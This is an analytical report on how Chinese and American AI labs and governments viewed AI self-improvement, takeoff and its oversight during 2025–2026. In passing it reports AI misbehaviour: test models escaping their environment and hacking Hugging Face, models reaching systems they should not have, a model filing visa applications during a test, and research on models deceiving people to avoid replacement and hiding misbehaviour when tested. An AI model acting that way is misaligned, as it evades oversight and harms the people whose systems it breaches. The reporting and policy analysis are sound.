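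Tang Jie, Z.ai's founder and chief scientist, was the most ambitious of the three. He suggested that computers' advantages in storage, programming and search might produce "superintelligence", though he described this as "perhaps exceeding human capabilities in certain areas". He was sure that 2026 would bring a major new method, perhaps in memory or continual learning. He also warned that the gap with the United States might still be widening, because the best American models are closed and open Chinese models can look better by comparison than they are.

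The moderator asked how likely it was that a Chinese team would lead the world in AI in three to five years. Yao thought the chances were quite high. Lin said 20%, and called that very optimistic. The conditions they discussed included chipmaking machines, business customers willing to pay and researchers willing to take risks. Nobody in the translated discussion started with the question of who would automate AI research first, as someone who expected a fast takeoff in that period would have.

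### A loop through the physical world

Qian finds a common idea in what many Chinese executives and scientists say about AGI, which is that AI will improve itself by acting in the physical world. Zhang Peng describes it as building a brain and then giving it hands and feet. The loop has four steps:

1. **Perceive.** The model takes in images and sound as well as text. Yan Junjie of MiniMax thinks AGI has to work this way.
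2. **Predict.** A "world model" simulates what would happen if the system took a certain action. The Beijing Academy of AI expects such models to become the main path to AGI, with AI predicting the next state of the world instead of the next word.
3. **Act.** A robot carries out the action. Local governments have paid for training centres where hundreds of robots practise real tasks, some by themselves and some under human remote control.
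4. **Learn.** The result goes back into the model as feedback, and the loop starts again.

American labs mostly expect the improvement to happen in software. In *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, the technology blogger 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026) found the same cycle in several published experiments: a system proposes a change, tries it, checks the result, saves what worked and builds it into the next round. The two loops have similar steps but use different materials.

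| Step | Physical loop | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Sights, sounds and touch | Code and the results of earlier experiments |
| Prediction | How the surroundings will respond | Which change will improve the system |
| Action | A robot does something | An AI agent runs an experiment on chips |
| Feedback | What happened in the world | A test score |
| What limits the speed | Robots, and the time physical actions take | Chips, and the quality of the tests |

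The physical loop implies a slower takeoff partly because each cycle takes longer. Software can test a short program in seconds, but a robot learning to pour tea can practise only as fast as the tea pours. Having many robots practise at once and share what they learn speeds this up, but the robots have to be built first.

Better software also does less to speed up the next round of progress in robotics than in AI research. In Forethought's toy model, AI research can accelerate because better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, but better robot software doesn't increase the number of robots. If each advance needed twice as much robot experience as the one before, and the number of robots doubled every two years, advances would come about two years apart until robots became good enough to speed up the factories that make them.

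The argument assumes that physical experience is necessary. With an accurate enough world model, robots could do most of their practice in simulation, which more chips can speed up. Qian reports that many researchers doubt this, because the real world is more complex than any simulation. But Wu thinks data from the physical world would let AI build its own training infrastructure, improve its data and redesign its own models. Those steps are AI research, so that part of his loop could run at the speed of software once the data existed.

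Qian also notes that Chinese researchers have not agreed on a path to AGI. The computer scientist Andrew Yao still expects large models to underpin later advances, and Zhang Bo and Zhou Bowen place robots at the final stage. The loop therefore reflects what many Chinese scientists think AGI needs, but it is a poor guide to how fast individual Chinese labs expect AI to improve.

### DeepSeek puts robots last

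DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng expects AI to improve itself before robots matter much. He told investors this in an almost four-hour closed meeting in May 2026, and a transcript leaked in July. An institutional investor in DeepSeek confirmed the record to the reporters 李 and 温 (2026), in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*. Huxiu, the business site that published the longest version, warned in *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”* (2026) that software had transcribed the recording, AI had tidied the text, and neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it. Individual figures may be wrong, but the general argument is probably reliable, because Jiang (2026) had reported before the leak, in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, that Liang kept stressing AGI to investors in May.

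Liang described progress as a staircase. The step for 2025 was models that reason in writing, and the step for 2026 is agents. The next step is continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training, which he thinks today's agents lack. He said a model with this ability could do everything people can, including developing its own next version, and called this point a "singularity" (奇点). He expects robots that do housework and look after the elderly only after that.

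This is much closer to the American labs' account than to the physical loop. It is also the clearest description of a takeoff by any of the Chinese founders, who before 2025 had mostly spoken of AGI as an endpoint. But Liang called the sequence a conjecture. When an investor asked when continual learning would arrive, he said the whole world was working on it and gave no date, though in 2024 he had given a range for AGI.

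Liang's talk of AGI in May 2026 is slightly easier to dismiss as fundraising than his earlier interviews, because this time he was speaking to investors. But he also told them that discussing a path to profit at any time in the past three years would have been a waste of time. He sets prices to recover the cost of equipment in ten months, although he thinks customers would pay twice as much. A founder who mainly wanted to attract money would be unlikely to make these points.

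### Code and model designs made by AI

Some Chinese organizations were automating parts of AI research before their leaders talked about recursive self-improvement. In February 2026, MiniMax claimed that AI was generating 80% of its new code. It wrote of approaching "infinite agent scaling" but did not mention recursive self-improvement, and other Chinese companies regarded MiniMax at the time as a commercial business with no AGI ambitions. Anthropic's comparable figure, more than 80% of the code it merged, is for May.

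The similar percentages don't mean that MiniMax's research was speeding up as much as Anthropic's. The companies counted slightly different things, and writing code is only part of a researcher's job. If coding takes half of the working week and AI removes 80% of that effort, the same work takes 60% as long. Researchers then become about 1.7 times as productive, or less if people have to check or repair the AI's code. That is well short of the tenfold gain in researchers' work that Cotra thinks is now needed to double overall progress.

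In September 2025, the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed lab, published research describing a system that records how AI agents use tools in real tasks and feeds those records straight back into training. The institute called this a "self-evolving closed loop". The system also found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days.

Searching for new designs is closer to recursive self-improvement than writing most of a company's code, because a better design could become the basis of the next model. But the number of designs found is a weak measure of progress, because designs that work in small tests often perform worse than expected at full size. A better measure is how many of the 100 would improve a large model. The institute presented the work as research on agents and linked it to the state's AI Plus targets, which fits Qian's observation that state-backed labs use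 the policy to justify research they already wanted to do.

### Z.ai's "smallest loop"

Chinese lab leaders began to discuss self-improvement much more openly in 2026. In March, Luo Fuli, who leads development of Xiaomi's MiMo model, told a state-backed technology forum in Beijing that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year. Chow (2026) reports in *China races against US for AI’s holy grail* that the audience included major policymakers, so at least some officials had heard the idea from a lab by then.

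Tang made the most detailed claim on 17 September. He said Z.ai had moved its GLM-5.3-Flash model onto a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese AI chips in two weeks, and that by the end the system handled 3.2 times as much work as at the start. An AI agent running on a related model, GLM-5.3, did most of the optimization, according to Yicai's *智谱创始人唐杰* (2026). In one case the agent traced a delay through code in two programming languages to a lock that the software never released. The fix cut the share of time lost to moving data from over 30% to under 1%.

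Tang wrote that Z.ai was still far from recursive self-improvement but that "the smallest loop" already existed, in which a model had improved the system that runs it, as reported in 凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026). People still set the goals, built the tests and reviewed every risky change. The agent rarely got stuck on writing code, but mostly because it could not tell why performance had dropped and a full test took hours. Engineers solved this by giving it quick checks on small parts of the system. Delays would be a much bigger problem for a loop that has to wait for robots.

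The gain of 3.2 times in two weeks is weak evidence of a takeoff because most of it probably can't be repeated. The agent was largely catching up with what Nvidia's customers already had. Z.ai started from a rough first version on unfamiliar chips with immature software. By the end, the cost of running the model was close to that on mainstream Nvidia chips, according to 爱范儿's *刚刚，智谱首个 RSI 成果发布，10 万国产卡用 GLM 造 GLM* (2026).

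Z.ai's more important plan is to train its next GLM model in environments that the current one helps to build. If this worked, it would meet 卡皮巴拉在硅谷's definition of recursive improvement, which requires each round to make the system better at the next one. The company had just raised 33.5 billion yuan and assigned 60% of it, about 20 billion, to recursive self-improvement. That is more than eight times the combined budget of the four funding calls for the state's AI megaproject between 2018 and 2022.

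A spending commitment of this size is better evidence of belief than a speech. But Z.ai counts producing training data, building training environments and tuning its infrastructure as recursive self-improvement, and it would need to do all of these anyway. The phrase had also become fashionable by September, when it could help a company raise money, though MiniMax had seen no need for it in February. 钛媒体's *RSI来了，AGI还远吗？* describes recursive self-improvement as a new trend among AI start-ups. Qu Ao, a former member of ByteDance's AI research team, told 凤凰网, in *AI巨头集体踩“刹车”，但距离真正的RSI还很遥远* (2026), that only partial loops worked so far and that the term was still a gimmick. He nevertheless thought the subject had become a real engineering problem in 2026, because agents could now work for long periods without help.

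Li (2026) reports in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* that by November, Tang was calling recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI and warning that it would make human oversight harder. Calling it a path to AGI describes how AI would reach human level, but not how quickly it would improve after that.

### Do they expect only AGI?

Chinese lab leaders' statements since 2025 fit poorly with the impression from earlier years that their labs expect AGI but not superintelligence.

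| Leader | When | Beyond human level? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu, Alibaba | September 2025 | Yes, as the ultimate goal | None |
| Zhang, Z.ai | September 2025 | In some respects only | By 2030 |
| Tang, Z.ai | January 2026 | Perhaps, in certain areas | None |
| Yao, Tencent | January 2026 | Not directly addressed; gradual self-learning | Began by 2025 |
| Liang, DeepSeek | May 2026 | Implied, since AI would build its own successors | None |

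Wu referred to superintelligence by name. Liang did not use the word, but he described a model that can do everything people can and then builds a better one, and such a model would not stay at human level for long. The claim is most accurate for Zhang, but he was talking about 2030 and did not rule superintelligence out.

The word also describes less capable AI in some of these statements than it does in American ones. AI has exceeded people "in certain areas" since computers beat the best chess players, so Tang claimed much less in January than Altman does in his forecasts. The larger difference between the two countries' labs is now over dates. None of these five predicted superintelligence and gave a year for it, as Altman has.

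### What the chip shortage explains

Chinese lab leaders would probably have higher expectations if they had more chips. Lin estimated that the United States had 10 to 100 times as much computing power as China. He said American labs devoted a huge amount of their computing power to research on the next generation of models, while Alibaba used most of its own to serve existing customers. Liang told investors that DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, and that training a model as large as the biggest American ones would take 50,000 of the newer GB300 chips, not counting those needed for research. He attributed every gap he saw between the countries, including the gap in talent, to computing power.

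This affects takeoff because automated researchers need chips for their experiments. In the formula Tadepalli uses, making researchers ten times as productive speeds up software progress about 3.5 times if their computing power stays the same, and ten times if it also grows tenfold. A Chinese lab could therefore automate as much of its research as an American one and still expect a slower takeoff.

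Qian suggests that the chip shortage also influences theory, since labs without enough chips have an incentive to prefer a path to AGI in which robots and factories matter more. This is plausible but explains only some of the views. In the 1980s, decades before the export controls, Zhang Bo pioneered research on robots that learn from their surroundings. Wu emphasizes physical data even though Alibaba runs China's largest cloud business, and Liang puts robots last even though he often complains about the chip shortage.

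Scarcity also gives labs a reason to automate software research. Z.ai's agent was trying to get more performance from Chinese chips whose documentation was so thin that engineers often had to guess. In *Import AI 482*, Clark describes AscendGYM, a Chinese benchmark that tests how well AI can write efficient low-level code for Huawei's chips. He thinks the benchmark will help China pursue "its own form of RSI".

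Liang's modest forecasts seem to come more from a shortage of chips than from doubt about AI. He told the investors that when people in Silicon Valley say larger models no longer bring worthwhile gains, they are describing Silicon Valley's experience, and that DeepSeek has never had enough chips to find out for itself. He thinks Chinese chips could lose their reputation for poor software within a year, leaving production capacity as the main constraint. If factories then deliver enough chips, his forecasts could become bolder even if his beliefs about AI stay the same.

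## American labs and the White House in 2026

In January 2026 Amodei warned that AI might start building its own successors within two years. At the time, the Trump administration was telling Americans to be less pessimistic about the technology. By December Trump had renamed it "Super Intelligence", his intelligence director was leading a task force on its risks, and the National Security Agency (NSA) had reportedly asked two labs to pause part of their research. Officials clearly saw AI as more powerful than they had in 2025, but there is much less evidence that they thought it was speeding up its own development.

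### Forecasts and targets

Amodei mentioned recursive self-improvement only in a footnote in October 2024, but *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 26 January 2026) treated it as already under way. The essay described a feedback loop, "gathering steam month by month", in which AI helps to build better AI. Amodei thought AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation by itself. Axios, in *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026), summarized the essay as a warning of civilization-level damage "absent smart, speedy intervention".

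OpenAI had set a similar goal. In October 2025 Altman announced that the company wanted an AI research assistant as good as an intern by September 2026, and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. The target shows that OpenAI was planning to automate its own research, but it is weaker evidence of what the company believed than a forecast would be, because a company can aim for a date it doesn't expect to meet.

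In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They wrote that the leading companies "could be close to automating AI research", and that AI might then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They argued that no company or country could safely slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to find ways to pace automated AI development.

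This appeal is harder to dismiss as marketing than a chief executive's essay, because the signatories work for competing companies and many presumably own shares that a slowdown could hurt. However, they asked only for the means to slow down later, and they gave up little by signing.

In the autumn, the founders of Google DeepMind forecast when human-level AI would arrive. The Free Press Journal reported in October that Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years and was "updating nearer and nearer". He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. His co-founder Shane Legg uses "minimal AGI" for a less demanding standard, closer to what a typical person can do. On 25 November, according to the news site Digg, Legg put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%.

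| Who | When | What they expected | By | About AI building AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | October 2025 | A fully automated AI researcher, as a target | March 2028 | Yes |
| Amodei | January 2026 | Possibly, AI that builds its successor by itself | January 2027 to January 2028 | Yes |
| 1,171 lab employees | July 2026 | Automated AI research, possibly close | No date | Yes |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI | Late 2028 to late 2029 | No |
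| Legg | November 2026 | Minimal AGI, probably | End of 2027 | No |

The last two forecasts don't cover what happens after AI reaches human level, so an official could accept both and still expect a slow takeoff.

### Sacks and the Pentagon

David Sacks, who had called the "Doomer narratives" wrong in August 2025, warned in January that pessimism about AI could cause the United States to lose its lead. He later gave up his post as the White House's "AI czar", but this is poor evidence that his views had lost favour. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) still described him as a Trump adviser at the end of September, and in October the president gave him a seat on the new task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*).

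The administration's worst conflict with a lab that winter was about who controls AI, not how fast it would improve. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Officials threatened both to force the company to cooperate under the Defense Production Act and to declare it a risk to the military's supply chain. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was essential and the second that it was a danger. At the end of February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth applied the supply-chain label, after which Anthropic sued.

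Cutting off a leading lab makes sense if rival models are about as good, as Sacks had argued. It would be reckless if the government thought that lab might soon pull permanently ahead. The dispute therefore suggests that the Pentagon did not expect Anthropic to lead a takeoff, at least not soon. But officials might also have thought AI was becoming too important for a private company to decide how the armed forces use it, a view that someone who expected a takeoff could share.

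### Mythos and the June order

In April Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on the security risks of advanced AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order doesn't mention Mythos, but most of its measures concern the kind of ability Mythos had demonstrated.

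The first of the order's two main parts is about defence. Within 30 days, officials were to strengthen the protection of government networks and set up a clearinghouse in which agencies and companies would find and fix software flaws together. They were also to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools to defend themselves.

The second part covers the models themselves, and officials had 60 days to set it up:

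1. Agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the NSA uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
3. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that defenders get the model early.

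Companies take part voluntarily, and Trump said that nothing in this part of the order authorizes compulsory licensing. Still, the July 2025 Action Plan set no deadline for testing frontier models and did not give the NSA power to classify them. The administration moved quickly once a model demonstrated a dangerous ability, which fits Lutnick's 2025 instruction to focus on "demonstrable risks".

The threshold depends entirely on hacking ability. It would not cover a model that made AI research twice as fast but was no better at cyberattacks than existing models. Both abilities rely heavily on programming, so the NSA's test would probably cover many of the models that matter for takeoff. But it would not measure how much those models speed up research.

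Officials also continued to stress adoption. The White House's fact sheet for the June order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), described the administration's "one goal" as getting the best and safest technology "deployed rapidly".

### The labs ask for a slower pace

Amodei made his most direct request on 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). He still expected progress to seem fast, but wanted safety work to have time to catch up. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer. METR's measurements, published in November, supported the claim that progress at Anthropic had accelerated, though METR dated the change to about October 2025.

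Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman and Musk were among those who responded favourably. The agreement followed the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned of grave danger to humanity. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, listed the main obstacles as competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit, and opposition from Trump.

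Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A leading company benefits if everyone slows down together, because it stays in front. This is a good reason to distrust a plan that Anthropic designs, but it doesn't explain why companies behind Anthropic supported the idea. A slowdown would keep them behind, and they may have accepted that because they expected to save money or thought the danger was real.

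The labs' support for a slowdown would be much better evidence of their beliefs if they had given something up for it. Altman postponed OpenAI's share sale until the company could "make confident safety decisions", but Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time. Anthropic listed its shares in November. That month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive proposed principles for legislation and described steps the company had taken voluntarily. Huamani and Chan observed that the leading companies could in theory slow down whenever they liked. Most of what they offered in September depended on others doing the same, so the offers committed them to little more than an ordinary forecast would have.

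### Trump renames AI

Ten days after Amodei's essay, Trump told the United Nations that American documents would now call AI "super intelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake. He promised to encourage the technology and rejected global control of it, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*. Fox News quoted him as saying that "whoever wins super intelligence wins". His position was nearly the opposite of what the labs' employees had requested in July, although his later talks with Xi Jinping may be a partial exception.

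If Trump meant "superintelligence" as the labs do, this was a stronger claim about lasting advantage than Amodei usually makes. But the order he signed on 29 September defines Super Intelligence as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes that definition, which covers any "machine-based system" that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals set by people, and so includes email spam filters.

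Before ordering US agencies to call AI "super intelligence", Trump asked his social media followers to choose between that name and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes, and the order mentions no other consultation, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026). Agencies had to use the new name in letters, websites and reports, but could leave existing rules and contracts unchanged. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to propose a definition for Congress to put into law. Agencies had no deadline for switching, according to *The government stops saying AI* (2026), from the site Inside the Suits.

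Trump reasoned in the order that today's systems do "much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence", and that they "amplify human ingenuity". He accepted that AI has become far more capable, but still described it as a tool that makes people better at their work. This fits Vance's promise in 2025 that AI would never replace human beings. Lab leaders who predict superintelligence, by contrast, usually mean a system that would no longer need the people it had been helping.

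The president had adopted the labs' word "superintelligence" but not the forecast they attach to it. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, used the term more as the labs do. He predicted that Congress would use "SI" only for a large model that was close to superintelligence or had reached it.

### An accord without a speed limit

On the day he signed the renaming order, Trump also hosted AI executives at the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Musk's xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of checks that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

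- **Controls.** Staff monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including any help it could give with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons. They also make sure it does not break into other systems.
- **Internal review.** A separate team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they find.
- **Outside review.** An independent auditor or evaluator does the same.
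- **The board.** A committee of independent directors receives reports from all of them.

The accord's first layer matters for takeoff because it starts during training. The June order's checks begin only shortly before release, so they could miss a model that had been doing AI research for months.

But the companies made no commitment about pace, Amodei's central request. The accord created no legal duties, although the signatories accepted that laws might eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start".

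The same day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed that models under test had reached systems they should not have. These incidents gave reason to doubt that labs can police themselves. The accord was probably a response to them more than to any forecast, since its text specifically covers models that hack without permission.

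### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force". Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Trump said the group would keep America in the lead in a technology "many say is bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and the Internet", according to AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

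The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. The charter gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. Members asked the president's science advisers for a report on three kinds of risk: cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". They discussed no new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited in Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

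They did ask for information. Michael is to build a system for labs to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards). The four leaders told companies that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated". Their first case was an Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications during a test.

An early-warning system would help a government that expected a takeoff only if it collected the right warnings. None of Stan's examples would show Clayton that a lab's research had doubled in speed. METR needed weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data to establish that. The task force could get such evidence more easily than most outsiders, because its chair runs the intelligence agencies and could ask to read METR's unredacted report in secret.

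It is also hard to judge whether the schedule is fast enough. 120 days is quick for a government, but the period ends in February 2027, the median date in the AI Futures Project's full model for AI that could replace the best human researchers. If that forecast is roughly right, officials will finish deciding who is responsible for AI at about the time the labs finish automating their research. If the more cautious forecasters are right, officials will finish years earlier.

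### A request to pause

In early December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. The agency reportedly wanted a small team to do any further work in coordination with the government. On 5 December the two companies published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public. They did not announce a pause, but they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

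This reversed the positions of September, when the labs wanted to slow down and the president wanted to press ahead. It also suggests that the NSA thinks AI can now make discoveries important enough to keep secret, and is far more than a product to sell or install.

The request does not imply that the NSA expects a takeoff. The agency tried to restrict academic research on cryptography in the late 1970s, before anyone expected machines to do that research. A newly found weakness in encryption threatens the country's secrets whether a person or a model finds it, even if AI never improves itself. The request covered one field, and the NSA reportedly did not ask the labs to stop automating AI research.

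### Which gap closed

In 2025 officials and labs disagreed about whether AI would soon be extraordinarily powerful, but by late 2026 they disagreed much less. Trump compared AI's importance with that of the Industrial Revolution, and his officials had built a classified test, a reporting system and a task force around what existing models could do. These officials had seen models break into real systems, so they could reach this view without trusting Amodei's forecasts.

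The disagreement about self-accelerating AI probably grew over the same period. The labs gave the subject a footnote in 2024 and later moved to a thousand signatures, a public target and a request to slow down. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, found it hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". By contrast, the June order, the reasons given for the new name, the reported terms of the accord and the task force's list of risks do not mention AI that improves AI. "Model control" could include it, but could equally mean preventing a chatbot from taking actions such as applying for visas.

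The financial evidence supports the same conclusion. In a June order, Trump asked the budget office to find out whether existing grants could help pay for AI that detects software flaws. He requested no new fund and made everything in the order depend on money Congress had already provided. Karpf reports that Anthropic was meanwhile telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion, about a quarter of what the world produces in a year. The figure describes possible rather than expected sales, but it makes sense only if AI can do a large share of all human work.

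The government restricted Chinese companies, most recently with a November rule on their use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, but asked American labs to hold back only on cryptography. If it had feared losing control of a takeoff, it would have had reason to accept the labs' offer to slow down, or at least to test whether they meant it. But Trump may have declined because he thought China would not slow down too, so his refusal does not prove that he rejected the labs' forecast.

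Many of the American officials who sounded most like the labs in 2026 worked outside the administration. In the first week of December, Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and asked Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. That Friday, Trump came a little closer to these concerns. Giella reports that he praised the new name again, then added that the technology might sometimes be "too super" and called for a little care. He didn't explain what he meant. The science advisers' report may be clearer than he was, and its most revealing detail will be whether it treats automated AI research as a separate risk.

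## Chinese official warnings and the Trump–Xi talks in late 2026

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal printed a warning that AI might threaten human survival. The five-year plan, published in March, had listed only data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy as AI dangers. In the months between, official outlets printed quite different views of AI, including on whether a machine could ever have aims of its own.

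### Official views from January to early November

On 9 January the *People's Daily* published *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (People's Daily, 2026), a conversation between its commentator Peng Fei and Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Peng asked why so many scientists and public figures had signed a statement calling for a pause in work on superintelligence. Zeng answered that AGI is a tool with many uses, at or near human level, whereas superintelligence would surpass people in every respect and be close to a living thing. He mentioned research in which language models deceived people to avoid being replaced, and hid misbehaviour when they noticed they were being tested.

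Peng objected that people had learned to manage every earlier technological revolution. Zeng replied that superintelligence can't be compared with any tool in history, because it might think independently. He thought the main risks were loss of control and "alignment failure", in which an AI's goals differ from human values. Even a small difference could be catastrophic once a very capable system acted on it.

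This is close to what American labs fear, and it appeared in the Party's newspaper. But Zeng was an invited expert on AI safety, and he expected superintelligence to be conscious, so a reader could easily conclude that it was a long way off. The labs' forecasts don't depend on AI being conscious.

In June *Hongqi Wengao*, a sister journal of the theory journal *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth"), printed nearly the opposite view. Yang Jianlei, a computer scientist at Beihang University, wrote in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (Hongqi Wengao, 2026) that AI is a new "tool of production" with no will or moral responsibility of its own. Yang thought that both panic about machines replacing people and blind faith in algorithms could lead to strategic mistakes. Yang also criticized "large-model worship" and wanted small, efficient models for particular industries, which someone who expected a takeoff led by the largest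 models would be unlikely to recommend.

A real incident in July made loss of control harder to dismiss. OpenAI lowered the safeguards on two models to test how well they could hack. The models escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, apparently because they inferred that it might hold material about the test. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Qiushi, 2026), a commentary on the journal's website, Zhong Yan wrote that more and more people saw loss of control as a real risk instead of science fiction. Zhong cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance that AI escapes control completely at 10–20%, but also Yann LeCun, who thinks such fears project human behaviour onto machines. Zhong partly blamed the American preference for leaving AI to the market, and asked leading companies everywhere to develop AI prudently.

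Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, has far more power than any of these writers, and his worries were different. His essay appeared on 13 September, the day after Amodei asked for a slower pace. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen listed six risks, beginning with "political security", because hostile forces could use AI to spread rumours cheaply and in bulk. He named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, but did not accuse anyone of using them against China. *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026) points out that he did not mention human extinction.

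Chen evidently followed the best American models closely, so his silence about extinction is unlikely to come from ignorance of what they could do. He was worried about people using AI against the Party. Chinese readers could find a warning about extinction in the state-run *Global Times*, which had reported a few days earlier that three Anthropic researchers thought uncontrolled AI might destroy humanity within the decade, according to *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026).

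On 3 November the National Development and Reform Commission promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the news portal 凤凰网 reported. Such standards could matter for takeoff if they covered models that a lab uses only internally. But "whole life cycle" is also a common phrase in product regulation, and the promise would make sense for a government worried mainly about fraud and deepfakes.

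### What *Qiushi* printed

The November essay *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qiushi, 2026), published under the name Qing Yuan, is about how countries should govern AI together. It describes AI as a technology capable of "autonomous iteration". Qing Yuan writes that advanced AI agents already show signs of continuous self-evolution, so traditional assessments can't predict what they will be able to do, and the technology keeps changing while regulators try to govern it.

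Qing Yuan then lists dangers that cross borders. People had forged recordings of politicians, criminals had used AI to attack several cities' water and electricity networks, and military systems were leaving commanders less time to decide. One sentence goes much further and makes three claims:

- Frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints.
- During an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI may develop goals that differ from what people expect.
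- This could even lead to major risks that threaten human survival.

Qing Yuan states the first claim as a fact, which is reasonable after the break-in at Hugging Face, and the other two as possibilities. But Qing Yuan does not use "may" for the intelligence explosion itself, as if it were already under way or certain to come. That would be a remarkable claim for a Party journal, but the Chinese term is ambiguous. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that some Chinese readers read it more loosely as an "intelligence burst". It could then mean the current AI boom, which would not need a "may".

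The surrounding text gives some support to the stronger meaning, because Qing Yuan describes AI as improving itself just before mentioning the explosion, and connects the explosion with goals that people did not intend. I. J. Good's 1965 idea of an intelligence explosion is the obvious source for this combination. But Qing Yuan doesn't explain how the process would work, how fast it would go or when it might start, and the essay never uses the word "superintelligence".

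### Remedies that don't match the danger

Most of Qing Yuan's proposals concern international cooperation. Qing Yuan says countries should share tools for detecting deepfakes and tracing software flaws, give poorer countries computing power and training, and make their rules more compatible. They should also build systems of laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, set red lines, and make sure AI always remains under human control.

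Qing Yuan does not call for a slowdown or pause, or for limits on model size or on AI that does AI research. The essay does not define the red lines or make demands of the labs, so in one respect it is milder than Zhong's July commentary. It also insists on leaving industry enough room to experiment.

Because countries distrust each other, Qing Yuan wants them to begin with "low-sensitivity" subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. This is sensible diplomacy if there are decades to build trust. It would be a strange place to start for someone who thought AI might threaten human survival within a few years, unless they also believed that nothing faster was politically possible. Qing Yuan does say that broad agreement is unlikely in the short term, so the proposals are only moderate evidence that Qing Yuan expects a long timeline.

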